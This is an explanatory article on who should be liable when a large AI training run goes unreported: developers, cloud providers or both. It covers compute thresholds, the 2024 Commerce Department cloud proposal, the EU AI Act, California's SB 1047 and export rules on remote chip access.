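# Who should be liable when an AI training run goes unreported: the developer, the cloud provider or both

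## What is unreported training, and who could have reported it?

Unreported training occurs when nobody tells a government about an AI training run that the law required someone to report. Since 2023, several laws and proposals have called for such reports once the computing power used to train a model passes a set amount. If the developer owns the computers, it is the only company that can be at fault for a missing report. But many developers rent computers from a cloud provider, and then either company could have reported the run. The dispute is over whether the developer, the cloud provider or both should be liable when neither did.

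### Renting chips

A training run is the process in which a model learns from data. A large language model starts out as billions of numbers, its parameters, with more or less random values. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next batch. Training the largest models takes weeks or months on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

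Few companies can afford to build a data center for such training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centers with tens of thousands of AI accelerators, chips made for the arithmetic used in training, and attributes renting to the large upfront cost of construction and to economies of scale. Companies usually rent through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes IaaS as the supply of processing, storage, networking or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. A firm that pays to use a finished chatbot is therefore not renting infrastructure in this sense.

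The developer rents a number of chips from a cloud provider for a period, connects to them over a network, loads its own code and data, and starts the run. The provider supplies power, cooling and repairs, and sends a bill. Sometimes a reseller rents capacity from the provider and rents it on to the developer.

Only the developer could have given a full account of the run, because it knows what it is training, on which data, and how long it means to continue. The provider could have reported that a large run was probably under way, since according to Heim and colleagues it has at least billing information and basic technical data on how the customer uses the hardware. It cannot check details such as the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data.

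Some AI firms run their own data centers, so the developer and the cloud provider can be the same company. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced research was taking place at or with the biggest operators, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. How a law splits liability between developer and provider matters only when the developer rents computing power from another company.

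### Counting operations

Regulators usually measure the size of a training run in operations. An operation is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Nobody counts them one at a time. A developer can estimate the total from the model itself: for the common designs of language model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text, or

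operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes to about 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The other estimate starts from the hardware:

operations ≈ chips × top speed of each chip × seconds × share of top speed achieved.

The last factor is always below one, and often well below, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

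A reporting threshold is the size above which a report is due. A threshold of 10^26 operations recurs in US proposals. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the Commerce Department's proposal of September 2024 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to clusters of connected chips capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

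A threshold this high affects very few cloud customers. Heim and colleagues put the cost of the workloads they have in mind at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But governments care about what the finished model can do, and the number of operations used to train it is at best a rough indicator of that.

The report can be due before training begins. Under the September 2024 proposal, as the legal research group LawAI explains it, any US company planning a sufficiently large run within the next six months would have had to tell the government each quarter, so a developer could have been in breach before starting the run. An incident report, by contrast, follows something that has already happened. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from June, would require certain developers to report AI incidents, and a training run that went smoothly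 would presumably give them nothing to report.

As of December 2026, no general federal duty to report training runs is in force in the United States. Commerce's 2024 reporting proposals drew on Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which a later order revoked on January 20, 2025, according to a presidential notice in the Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025). The database AGORA, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the January 2024 proposal for cloud providers as not enacted. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to their strongest models, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress,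 a think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April amount to a licensing regime anyway. Even if that is right, permission to release a model is different from a report that someone is training one. In Congress, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills on advanced AI, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, all of them still proposals on December 4. The closest thing to a binding federal rule on rented computing is a narrower export rule, in effect since November 19 and described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires licenses for advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go to data centers providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries.

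### Duty and liability

A duty to report sets who must file, when, and with what information. Liability for a missing report, meaning who faces a penalty if none arrives, is a separate part of the rule, and lawmakers can place it on a different company. The January 2024 proposal contained both parts. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by the law firm Fenwick, mentions a requirement that cloud providers report certain foreign customers' transactions and notes "significant civil and criminal penalties".

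A company can make a commitment that carries no legal penalty. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke the accord might be embarrassed, but the accord sets no fine for a court to impose. Conversely, a statute could require only the developer to file but let the government collect a penalty from the cloud provider when the developer fails to.

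In that last arrangement the provider is liable for someone else's breach, whereas primary liability is liability for one's own. With cloud providers the two are easy to confuse, because a provider's own duty may concern what its customer does. The law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* that the January 2024 proposal would have required a provider to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, and the government could infer that awareness from willful blindness. A provider that knew and didn't report would have broken its own duty, so its liability would have been primary even though the run was the customer's. It would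 have been liable even if the customer had broken no rule.

To hold a cloud provider liable for a customer's missing report, the government has to show that the developer was required to file one and didn't. The provider can avoid this liability only by getting the developer to file or by turning the developer away, whereas it could meet a reporting duty of its own by filing a report itself.

### How a run goes unreported

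The developer may know that a report is due and hide the run, for instance by dividing the work among several accounts, renting through a reseller under another company's name, or telling the provider that the chips are for something other than training. Heim and colleagues point out that governments often depend on AI companies to report on themselves, and that growing incentives to hide information may make those reports unreliable. This is a reason to expect some concealment, but not a basis for estimating how much.

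The developer may instead misjudge the run's size or its own legal position, without intending to deceive the government. Size can be hard to calculate, partly because models go through several stages of training. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification by the developer. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and, some months later, 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, each stage is below the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above it. A developer might also overlook that a duty covers planned runs, or start a quarter with plans for a small run and end it with a large one.

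In the remaining case, the provider's staff notice from the size of the order or the pattern of use that a customer is very likely training a model above the threshold, but they don't report it. They may believe that reporting is the customer's job or that the contract forbids disclosure, or they may not want to lose a large account. Whether their silence breaks the law depends on whether the provider had a duty to report. A provider that noticed nothing is a separate case. Fault is hard to assign mostly because such a provider is hard to distinguish from one that chose not to look.

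These causes can overlap. A developer may hide a run from the government while its provider knows about it, or make an honest mistake that the provider could have corrected. In each case, a regulator that discovers the run a year later starts with a large model and no report, and has to work out the cause. Lawmakers must decide who is liable before anyone knows which kind of failure has occurred.

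### Three allocations

Lawmakers have three basic ways to allocate liability for a missing report.

Under developer-only liability, the government can penalize only the developer. The cloud provider may still have to keep records or answer an investigator's questions, but it faces no penalty for its customer's failure to report.

Under provider-only liability, the cloud provider must report large training runs on its machines, and only the provider faces a penalty if it doesn't. The developer has no duty to report. The January 2024 proposal came close to this arrangement for foreign customers.

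Under liability for both, the government can penalize either company or both. Each company may have its own duty to report, so that one unreported run involves two breaches with separate penalties. Or the developer alone may have the duty, with the provider liable for the developer's failure. A rule can also regulate both kinds of company without making both liable for an unreported run. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the September 2024 proposal as a requirement for AI developers and cloud providers. But as LawAI describes it, the duty concerning hardware fell on companies planning to build or acquire large clusters, so a cloud provider could have reported its cluster in full without mentioning a customer's training run.

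In a hypothetical case, the law sets the reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations. A developer with few assets with which to pay a penalty rents 20,000 Nvidia H100 data-center chips from a cloud provider for 90 days and uses them to train a model. Neither the developer nor the provider files a report.

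## What did the 2024 Commerce proposal require of cloud providers?

The 2024 proposal would have required US cloud providers to find out which of their customers were foreign, verify those customers' identities, and tell the Commerce Department when one of them arranged to train a large AI model that could be useful for hacking. The customers would not have had to file anything. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal on January 29, 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (89 Fed. Reg. 5698) and took comments until April 29. Most of it covers identity checks and has little to do with AI, because the proposal combined instructions from two presidents.

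### Two executive orders

The identity checks go back to an order from January 19, 2021, the day before Donald Trump's first term ended. In *Executive Order 13984*, Trump (2021) found that foreign hackers were renting American servers, then moving elsewhere and destroying the evidence before officials could obtain it through legal process. The order, which contains nothing about AI, gave Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring US IaaS providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtained an account. It also let Commerce exempt providers with good security practices, and ban or restrict accounts for foreign persons or countries with a record of abuse.

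Commerce missed the deadline. It published a preliminary notice in September 2021, which drew 21 comments, but still had no full proposal when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Section 4.2(c) of that order, as the Bureau of Industry and Security summarized it, told Commerce to propose a rule requiring US providers to report whenever a foreign person transacts with them to train a large AI model with capabilities that could be used for malicious cyber activity (a "covered model"). The order left Commerce to determine the technical conditions that make a model covered. At a minimum, each report would have to identify the foreign person and disclose the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers would have to submit equivalent reports to their US provider or lose access to its products. Section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to foreign resellers' customers.

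### Identifying customers

The proposal would have required each US provider to have a written customer identification program suited to its size, products and risks. The program would have had to let the provider determine whether a prospective customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. So a developer incorporated in Delaware would have had a non-US beneficial owner if a Canadian founder in Toronto held 40 percent of its shares.

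The proposal would have required providers to collect foreign customers' and foreign owners' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses from which they used the account. Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers, but Commerce left them out as too burdensome. Before opening an account, the provider would have had to verify the person's identity through documents, other methods or both, until it could form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its program would have had to specify when to refuse or close an account if verification failed, and on what terms the customer could use it in the meantime. The provider would have kept the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

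Every year the provider would have certified to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated the program. On the certification form, it would also have described its procedures for identifying when a foreign person transacts to train a covered model, and the tools it used to detect such a run. The proposal did not require a provider to have a detection tool, but a provider without one would have had to leave that part of the form mostly blank, and Commerce could use the forms to decide which providers to assess. After an assessment, Commerce could recommend changes and request an audit.

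### Foreign resellers

The proposal treated a US reseller as a provider with the same duties, though the reseller could adopt its supplier's customer identification program if the two agreed. A US provider with foreign resellers would have had to ensure that each one maintained a program of the same standard, include that program in its own yearly filings, and give Commerce a copy within ten calendar days of a request.

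The Bureau of Industry and Security described the provider's duty to drop a bad reseller in two different ways. In the preamble, which explains the proposal, a provider that receives evidence of a reseller's failure must end the relationship within 30 calendar days. Under section 7.303(e) of the proposed regulation, a provider with such evidence must take steps to close the account, and the 30-day limit applies if the provider knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem or if keeping the reseller otherwise raises the risk of malicious use. Only the regulation would have become binding, so a careless reseller would probably have had a chance to fix its program before being dropped.

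The proposal set a different procedure, with no fixed number of days, for resellers that failed to pass on training reports. A provider that found signs of this failure had to notify the reseller and ask it to confirm in writing, with evidence, that it was complying or had fixed the problem. If the reseller still did not comply, the provider had to suspend service until it received adequate assurances.

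### The training report

Proposed section 7.308 would require a US provider to file a report whenever it has "knowledge" of a covered transaction, which means a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that results or could result in the training of a covered model. Transactions include any transfer of value, "proposed or completed", so a report could be due before the customer had used any computing power. A transaction that was not covered at first would become covered if a change in the arrangements meant that it could result in the training of a covered model.

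The Bureau of Industry and Security gave four examples. The simplest is a foreign company that signs an agreement to train a covered model on a US provider's computers. In another, a US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. AI companies do raise money this way, so providers would have had to consider the rule when making investments as well as when selling computing services.

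In the remaining two examples, a US company trains the model itself for a foreign client. One run seems too small or too weak to report at first, but becomes reportable when adjustments during training give the company reason to believe the model will qualify. The other run uses computing infrastructure in a third company's building, and Commerce made the company training the model responsible for the report, rather than the building's owner. This is the closest the proposal comes to imposing a duty on developers. It is hard to reconcile with the rest of section 7.308, which applies to IaaS providers, because a firm that trains models for clients might not rent out any infrastructure, and Commerce did not explain the connection.

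The deadlines are short:

| Event | Who files, and with whom | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered transaction with a provider's customer | Provider, with Commerce | 15 calendar days from the transaction or from knowledge of it |
| Covered transaction with a foreign reseller's customer | Reseller, with the provider | 15 calendar days from the transaction or from knowledge of it |
| The same reseller transaction | Provider, with Commerce | 30 calendar days from the transaction |
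| Commerce requests more information | Provider, with Commerce | 15 calendar days from the request |
| Provider learns that a report was inaccurate | Provider, with Commerce | 15 calendar days from that knowledge |

The proposal has no rule for choosing whether the reporting deadline runs from the date of the transaction or the date the provider learns of it. A provider that learns of a covered run in the sixth week would be almost a month late if the transaction date applies, but on time if the date of knowledge does. The later date is the more sensible reading because the duty to report arises only with knowledge. The problem is worse with resellers. The provider's 30 days run from the transaction alone, so if a reseller first discovers a covered run on day 40, its provider is already late.

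As for contents, the report had to identify the foreign customer and its owners in much the same detail as the customer identification program. It also had to include:

- the estimated number of operations in the run
- the expected start and completion dates
- information on training practices, including the model of the main AI chip
- policies for storing and protecting the trained model's weights (its parameters)
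- any security breach or insider incident in the previous four years that led to unauthorized access to model weights or source code

This is much more than the order's minimum. A provider knows which chips it has rented out, but it would have had to ask the customer for most of the other information, and then certify that the whole report was "true, correct, and complete". Section 7.308 does not require the customer to answer, though providers would presumably have written that requirement into their contracts.

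### Runs and companies outside the proposal

The proposal's largest omission was American developers. Once a provider had verified that a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, none of the other rules would have applied to that account. The definition of a US person covered citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law together with their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. If the developer in the earlier example, with its 20,000 rented chips, were an American company with American owners, neither it nor the provider would have owed Commerce a report under this proposal, even if the provider knew exactly what the run was.

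The proposal also excluded foreign cloud companies, even those owned by American ones. After commenters objected to covering foreign subsidiaries, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to clarify that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider is not itself a US provider. A foreign branch would still have been covered because it is part of the US company. Whether a run had to be reported could therefore depend on the cloud company's legal form. A subsidiary that owned and rented out its own data center in Dublin would not have been covered, but one that resold its parent's capacity would presumably have counted as a foreign reseller and had to pass on reports.

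The proposal did not require the foreign developer to report its own training run, and it allowed only indirect penalties against the developer.

### Penalties

Trump's order had set no penalties, so Commerce proposed to use the penalties in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which both orders relied. The Act allows the president to regulate certain transactions with a foreign connection after declaring a national emergency. Proposed section 7.309 prohibits, among other things, failing to submit a required report, failing to maintain a customer identification program, dealing with a foreign reseller that has no such program, failing to suspend a reseller when section 7.308 requires it, and making false or misleading statements to Commerce.

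The maximum civil penalty per violation was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For large training runs, the second figure would be greater. Renting 20,000 chips for 90 days (43.2 million chip-hours) at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost $86.4 million, and the maximum penalty for not reporting it would be $172.8 million. Willful violations carried criminal penalties of up to $1 million in fines and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected unintentional violations to lead to civil penalties more often than criminal ones.

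Commerce described the violation in the preamble as failing to report a transaction that the provider "knows or should know" about. Section 7.308 uses only the word "knowledge", as defined in the export rules. The two standards may not be equally strict, which would matter to a provider that was merely careless.

Section 7.309 applies to any person, so a developer might be liable under it. It prohibits false statements to Commerce made "indirectly through any other person", which seems to cover a developer that lies to its provider about a run and has the provider pass the lie on. The civil penalty also extends to anyone who "knowingly causes" a violation. But if the developer's deception keeps the provider from ever knowing about the run, the provider has no duty to report it, so the developer hasn't caused a missed report. Commerce could still argue that the developer had concealed a material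 fact from it, but this argument would be weak against a developer that told no lies and simply kept quiet. Many of these developers would also have been abroad, where the United States has more trouble collecting penalties.

### The exemption

Under proposed section 7.306, a provider could apply to the Secretary of Commerce for an exemption from most of the paperwork if it ran an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The program would have to identify red flags of malicious cyber activity, detect and respond to them, and keep its list of red flags up to date, with approval and oversight from the board or a senior manager. The Secretary would consult the heads of the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence agencies before deciding, and could revoke the exemption at any time. Cooperating with law enforcement and belonging to an industry consortium for sharing data on abuse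 would count in a provider's favor.

The exemption covered the identity checks and yearly certifications but not sections 7.308 and 7.309, so an exempt provider would still have had to file training reports and would have faced the same penalties for missing one. Because the reports concerned only foreign persons, the provider would have needed some way to tell which customers were foreign, even without the identity checks.

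A deterrence program would not necessarily have helped the provider notice those runs either, because its red flags are signs of hacking, and a large training run by a paying customer shows none of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have recognized this gap. It asked commenters which red flags, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign person was training a covered model, but it never adopted any.

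### How many companies, at what cost

Commerce estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. For the low figure, it counted only a core group of US providers, assuming that they sell directly to customers rather than through domestic resellers. For the high figure, it added all 1,812 US firms that the Census Bureau counted as telecommunications resellers in 2020, although it expected that most of them do not resell IaaS. It estimated total yearly costs at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, which is too wide a range to be of much use for judging whether the rule was worth having.

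The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for web hosts, data centers and cloud companies, thought even the high count was too low. It pointed to another census category, computing infrastructure and related services, with more than 17,000 entities. It also compared Commerce's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per identity check with a survey in which global banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Banks face different rules and hold people's money, so that comparison probably overstates the cost for a cloud provider. One of the coalition's members gave a more relevant estimate, that setting up a customer identification program could take a smaller company at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million.

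Nearly all of this cost comes from identity checks, which apply to every foreign customer however small, so a rule requiring only training reports would have cost the industry far less. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that processing the reports from and about foreign resellers and customers, including training reports, would take each affected company at most a week of a manager's time and a week of a lawyer's per year. It put the average time to fill in a single training report at 20 minutes. That seems optimistic for a document that includes a foreign developer's breach history, but few customers train models large enough to need one.

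### Legal objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the proposal exceeded the emergency-powers statute in two ways. First, the statute covers transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Providers would have to check every customer to find out who is foreign, so the coalition argued that Commerce would in effect be regulating purely domestic sales. Second, the statute bars the president from regulating the cross-border exchange of information or informational materials, even indirectly. The coalition thought the proposal regulated this exchange indirectly by raising the cost of services such as proxies and domain-name systems.

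These objections are serious for the identity checks but weaker against the training report, since a covered transaction has a foreign party by definition and renting thousands of chips is hard to describe as an exchange of information. But if the statute requires a foreign interest, as the first objection holds, Commerce could not have used it to make providers report the training runs of wholly American developers. The gap for domestic runs was therefore a matter of legal authority as well as policy, and closing it would probably take an act of Congress.

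The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's stronger complaint is about the technical conditions for the training report. The proposal never specifies how large or capable a model must be to be covered. Its definition includes "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose serious security risks, but also models with other "technical parameters of concern". The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to set the conditions later, in what it called interpretive rules, and suggested that they might include the amount of computing power used in training. Until then, the coalition argued, a provider would have to treat every foreign customer's AI model as covered, because almost any model could help a hacker with something.

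The coalition also argued that Commerce would need to invite public comment on any rule deciding which models providers must report. US agencies may skip this step for interpretive rules, but those can only explain what an existing rule already means, and the coalition said this one would create new obligations, whatever Commerce called it. Commerce had weakened its position by writing in the preamble that its determination would be "binding". It could have avoided the problem by setting a threshold number of operations in the proposal, as it did in September 2024 when it proposed reporting duties for US developers.

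The coalition wanted Commerce to withdraw the whole proposal. Failing that, it asked for safe harbors, including one that would let providers rely on a customer's own certification about its model.

### What remains of the proposal

Commerce never issued a final rule, though it doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal. Because a proposed rule isn't binding, no provider has ever had to file a training report under section 7.308.

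The legal basis for the identity checks is still in place. In March 2026 the president continued the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks for another year from April 1, and the Federal Register notice lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures still in effect. That order directs Commerce to propose identity rules and grants it emergency powers, so in principle Commerce could take up that half of the proposal again.

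The training report lost its legal basis in January 2025, when section 4.2(c) was revoked with the rest of Order 14110. The case for resting the report on the 2021 order alone looks thin, because that order provides for identity checks and customer records, but only for encouraging providers to tell the government about threats. The order does allow Commerce to use the statute's powers as necessary to carry out the order's purposes, which include deterring foreign hackers from using American servers, and a government lawyer might argue that training a model for hacking is one such use. The proposed regulation's list of legal authorities also names the 2021 order and omits Order 14110, though this may have been an oversight. A new executive order would be safer, and the president could issue one under the existing emergency.

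Export controls rest on separate authority, and Commerce has kept using them. In 2025, it gave notice that a company may need a license to supply advanced chips or support to a cloud provider if it knows they will be used to train AI models for parties located or headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. The November 2026 license requirement for data centers that serve such companies applies even when only the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, as Morrison Foerster notes. Under these rules, a supplier has to ask for permission before a transaction. A French or Japanese developer's nationality does not trigger that requirement when it rents American chips for a very large run, and because the training-report requirement never took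 effect, its provider has no general duty to tell Commerce about the run.

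## How have other rules divided the duty between developers and infrastructure owners?

Most rules about large training runs put the duty on the developer. A few also give duties to whoever owns or operates the computers, and one US export rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, applies only to the infrastructure side. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill that has passed only the US House, would give the Commerce Department more power over cloud services.

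| Rule | Who has the duty | Trigger | Fault standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developer | General-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Intent or negligence, for fines | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Order 14110, section 4.2(a) | Developer; owner of a large cluster | Model above 10^26 operations; cluster of 10^20 operations per second | None stated | Ended January 20, 2025 |
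| September 2024 Commerce proposal | Developer; owner of a large cluster | Current or planned run above 10^26 operations; cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Willfulness | Never final |
| California's SB 1047 | Developer; operator of a large cluster | Model above 10^26 operations and $100 million; customer using enough computing power to train one | None stated for operators | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
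| Export rule, section 744.24 | Chip exporter; owner or operator of a data center abroad | More than 12,000,000 total processing performance (a measure of combined chip speed) for companies from China and certain other countries | Knowledge | In effect since November 19, 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nobody, until Commerce writes rules | Foreign person's remote access to controlled items, if Commerce finds a serious risk | Definition extends to negligence | Passed the House; pending in the Senate |

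Any duty these rules place on an infrastructure owner is separate from its customer's duties. None of the rules would make a cloud provider liable because its customer failed to file a report.

### Developer-only rules

The EU AI Act contains the clearest binding duty to tell a government about a large model. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 51 presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. The Act confusingly calls the developer a "provider", meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

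Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer that has planned a run of 3 × 10^25 operations therefore can't wait for the run to finish. The reason given in the Act's preamble is that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing power in advance, so a developer can know early that its model will qualify. The cloud provider that takes the booking could also know early, but the Act gives cloud providers no part in the notification.

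The way the EU counts operations helps explain why. According to the preamble, the total includes the original training run, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data (training text or images that another model produces). A developer could generate the data on one cloud provider's computers, train on another's, and fine-tune on its own computers. Neither provider could work out the total, even with perfect records of its own machines.

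A developer that has passed the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. If the Commission discovers an unreported model, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk, which brings it under the Act's safety duties from then on. The Commission can also fine the developer for the missing notice, up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Failing to estimate the size of a run would presumably count as negligence, but a developer that made a careful estimate and was wrong might escape a fine.

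Article 54 of the Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the regulator's questions. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the regulator why. The EU therefore uses a third party to reach foreign developers, but the developer chooses that party and gives it access to the documents, whereas a cloud provider may know little more than what it has rented out.

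The duty to notify the European Commission works because a developer that wants European customers has something to lose. The duty depends on where the developer markets the model, so a company that trains a model on rented computers in Frankfurt but sells it only in Asia doesn't seem to have to notify the Commission.

Two American states also place reporting duties on developers, though neither requires them to report that a training run is under way. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety documents and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

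### Federal reports from developers and cluster owners

Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order behind the January 2024 proposal for cloud providers, had a separate section on reports from companies. Section 4.2(a) directed Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government gather information about industries important to defense, to require two kinds of report. In one, companies developing powerful models, or showing an intent to, had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected the training process, who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they secured the weights. They also had to report the results of tests in which people attacked the model to find its flaws.

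The other report was about hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to disclose its existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce set permanent conditions, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, its internal network ran at more than 100 gigabits per second, and it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. The threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

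After a pilot survey of companies, Commerce proposed permanent rules in September 2024. The proposal kept the 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Developers and cluster owners would both have had to send the quarterly notices and then answer Commerce's questions within 30 days. Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to qualify, few enough for it to question each in detail.

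The hardware reports would not have covered customers' training runs. At best, they would have given officials a list of places to ask about, which is somewhat useful when only a few clusters in the country are large enough for a reportable run.

Many rented clusters would have been too small to report. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second at top speed, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 of them. The 20,000 chips in the hypothetical case are a fifth of that number. Unless they were part of a larger connected cluster, the cloud provider would not have had to report its hardware, however long the developer used it. Yet a cluster a third of the threshold size, running at 40 percent of top speed, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three months.

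The penalties were small for companies of this kind. Under the Defense Production Act, a person who willfully fails to supply required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. At $2 per chip-hour, $10,000 pays for 20,000 chips for 15 minutes. The risk of prison might matter to an executive, but prosecutors would have to prove willfulness, which would be hard if the developer had merely miscounted. The January 2024 proposal would have exposed the cloud provider to a civil penalty of $172.8 million for the same rental to a foreign customer.

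Commerce's two proposals assigned the reporting duty to whichever company the department could most easily reach. American developers would have reported their own training runs, and American cloud providers would have reported those of foreign customers. A foreign developer using a foreign-owned data center abroad would generally have fallen outside both proposals.

### Cluster operators in SB 1047

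California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, went further than the federal proposals in one respect, because it would have made cluster operators ask what their customers were doing. It defined a computing cluster much as Order 14110 had, with the same capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The duties would have applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", initially defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

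The operator needed written procedures for dealing with such a customer. It had to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat the checks before each further use on that scale
- keep the IP addresses used to access or administer the cluster, with the date and time of each access
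- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models

The operator also had to keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request. It had no duty to report anything unprompted, even if it concluded that a customer was about to train a covered model. The developer, by contrast, had to send the attorney general an edited version of its safety protocol before training began, which would have alerted the state to the model. An official who suspected that a protocol was missing could have asked the operator for its recorded assessment of the customer. The operator could therefore have provided useful evidence without having to monitor every job on its machines.

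The operator's maximum penalty was $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations. The operator was liable for its own failure to make the checks, so one that asked the right questions, kept its records and believed a plausible lie would have complied. The developer's main civil penalty was far larger, up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, but the attorney general could seek it only if the violation caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Without such harm or threat, an operator could still have been fined for missing paperwork, while a developer would mostly have risked a court order.

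The cost condition would have excluded some very large runs. The rental in the hypothetical case costs $86.4 million, which is less than $100 million, so its model would not have been covered even if training took more than 10^26 operations. The condition would have excluded more runs as computing got cheaper.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be equally dangerous. He did not object specifically to the cluster operators' duties, but State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, omitted them from SB 53, his bill the next year. California therefore offers no evidence about how such duties work in practice.

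### Licensing access to chips abroad

For years the US Commerce Department held that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this view to an advisory opinion of January 2009. Commerce reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. An export was a shipment of hardware or a transfer of software or technology. A customer in Shanghai who logged in to a server in Singapore received neither, as long as no controlled code or technology went back to Shanghai, so the customer could rent chips that could not lawfully be shipped to it without a license.

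Commerce began to close this gap through its controls on chip sales. A January 2026 licensing policy in the Federal Register lets the department approve certain sales to China if, among other conditions, the buyer uses "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips. The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds section 744.24 to the export regulations and makes remote customers a reason to require a license in the first place.

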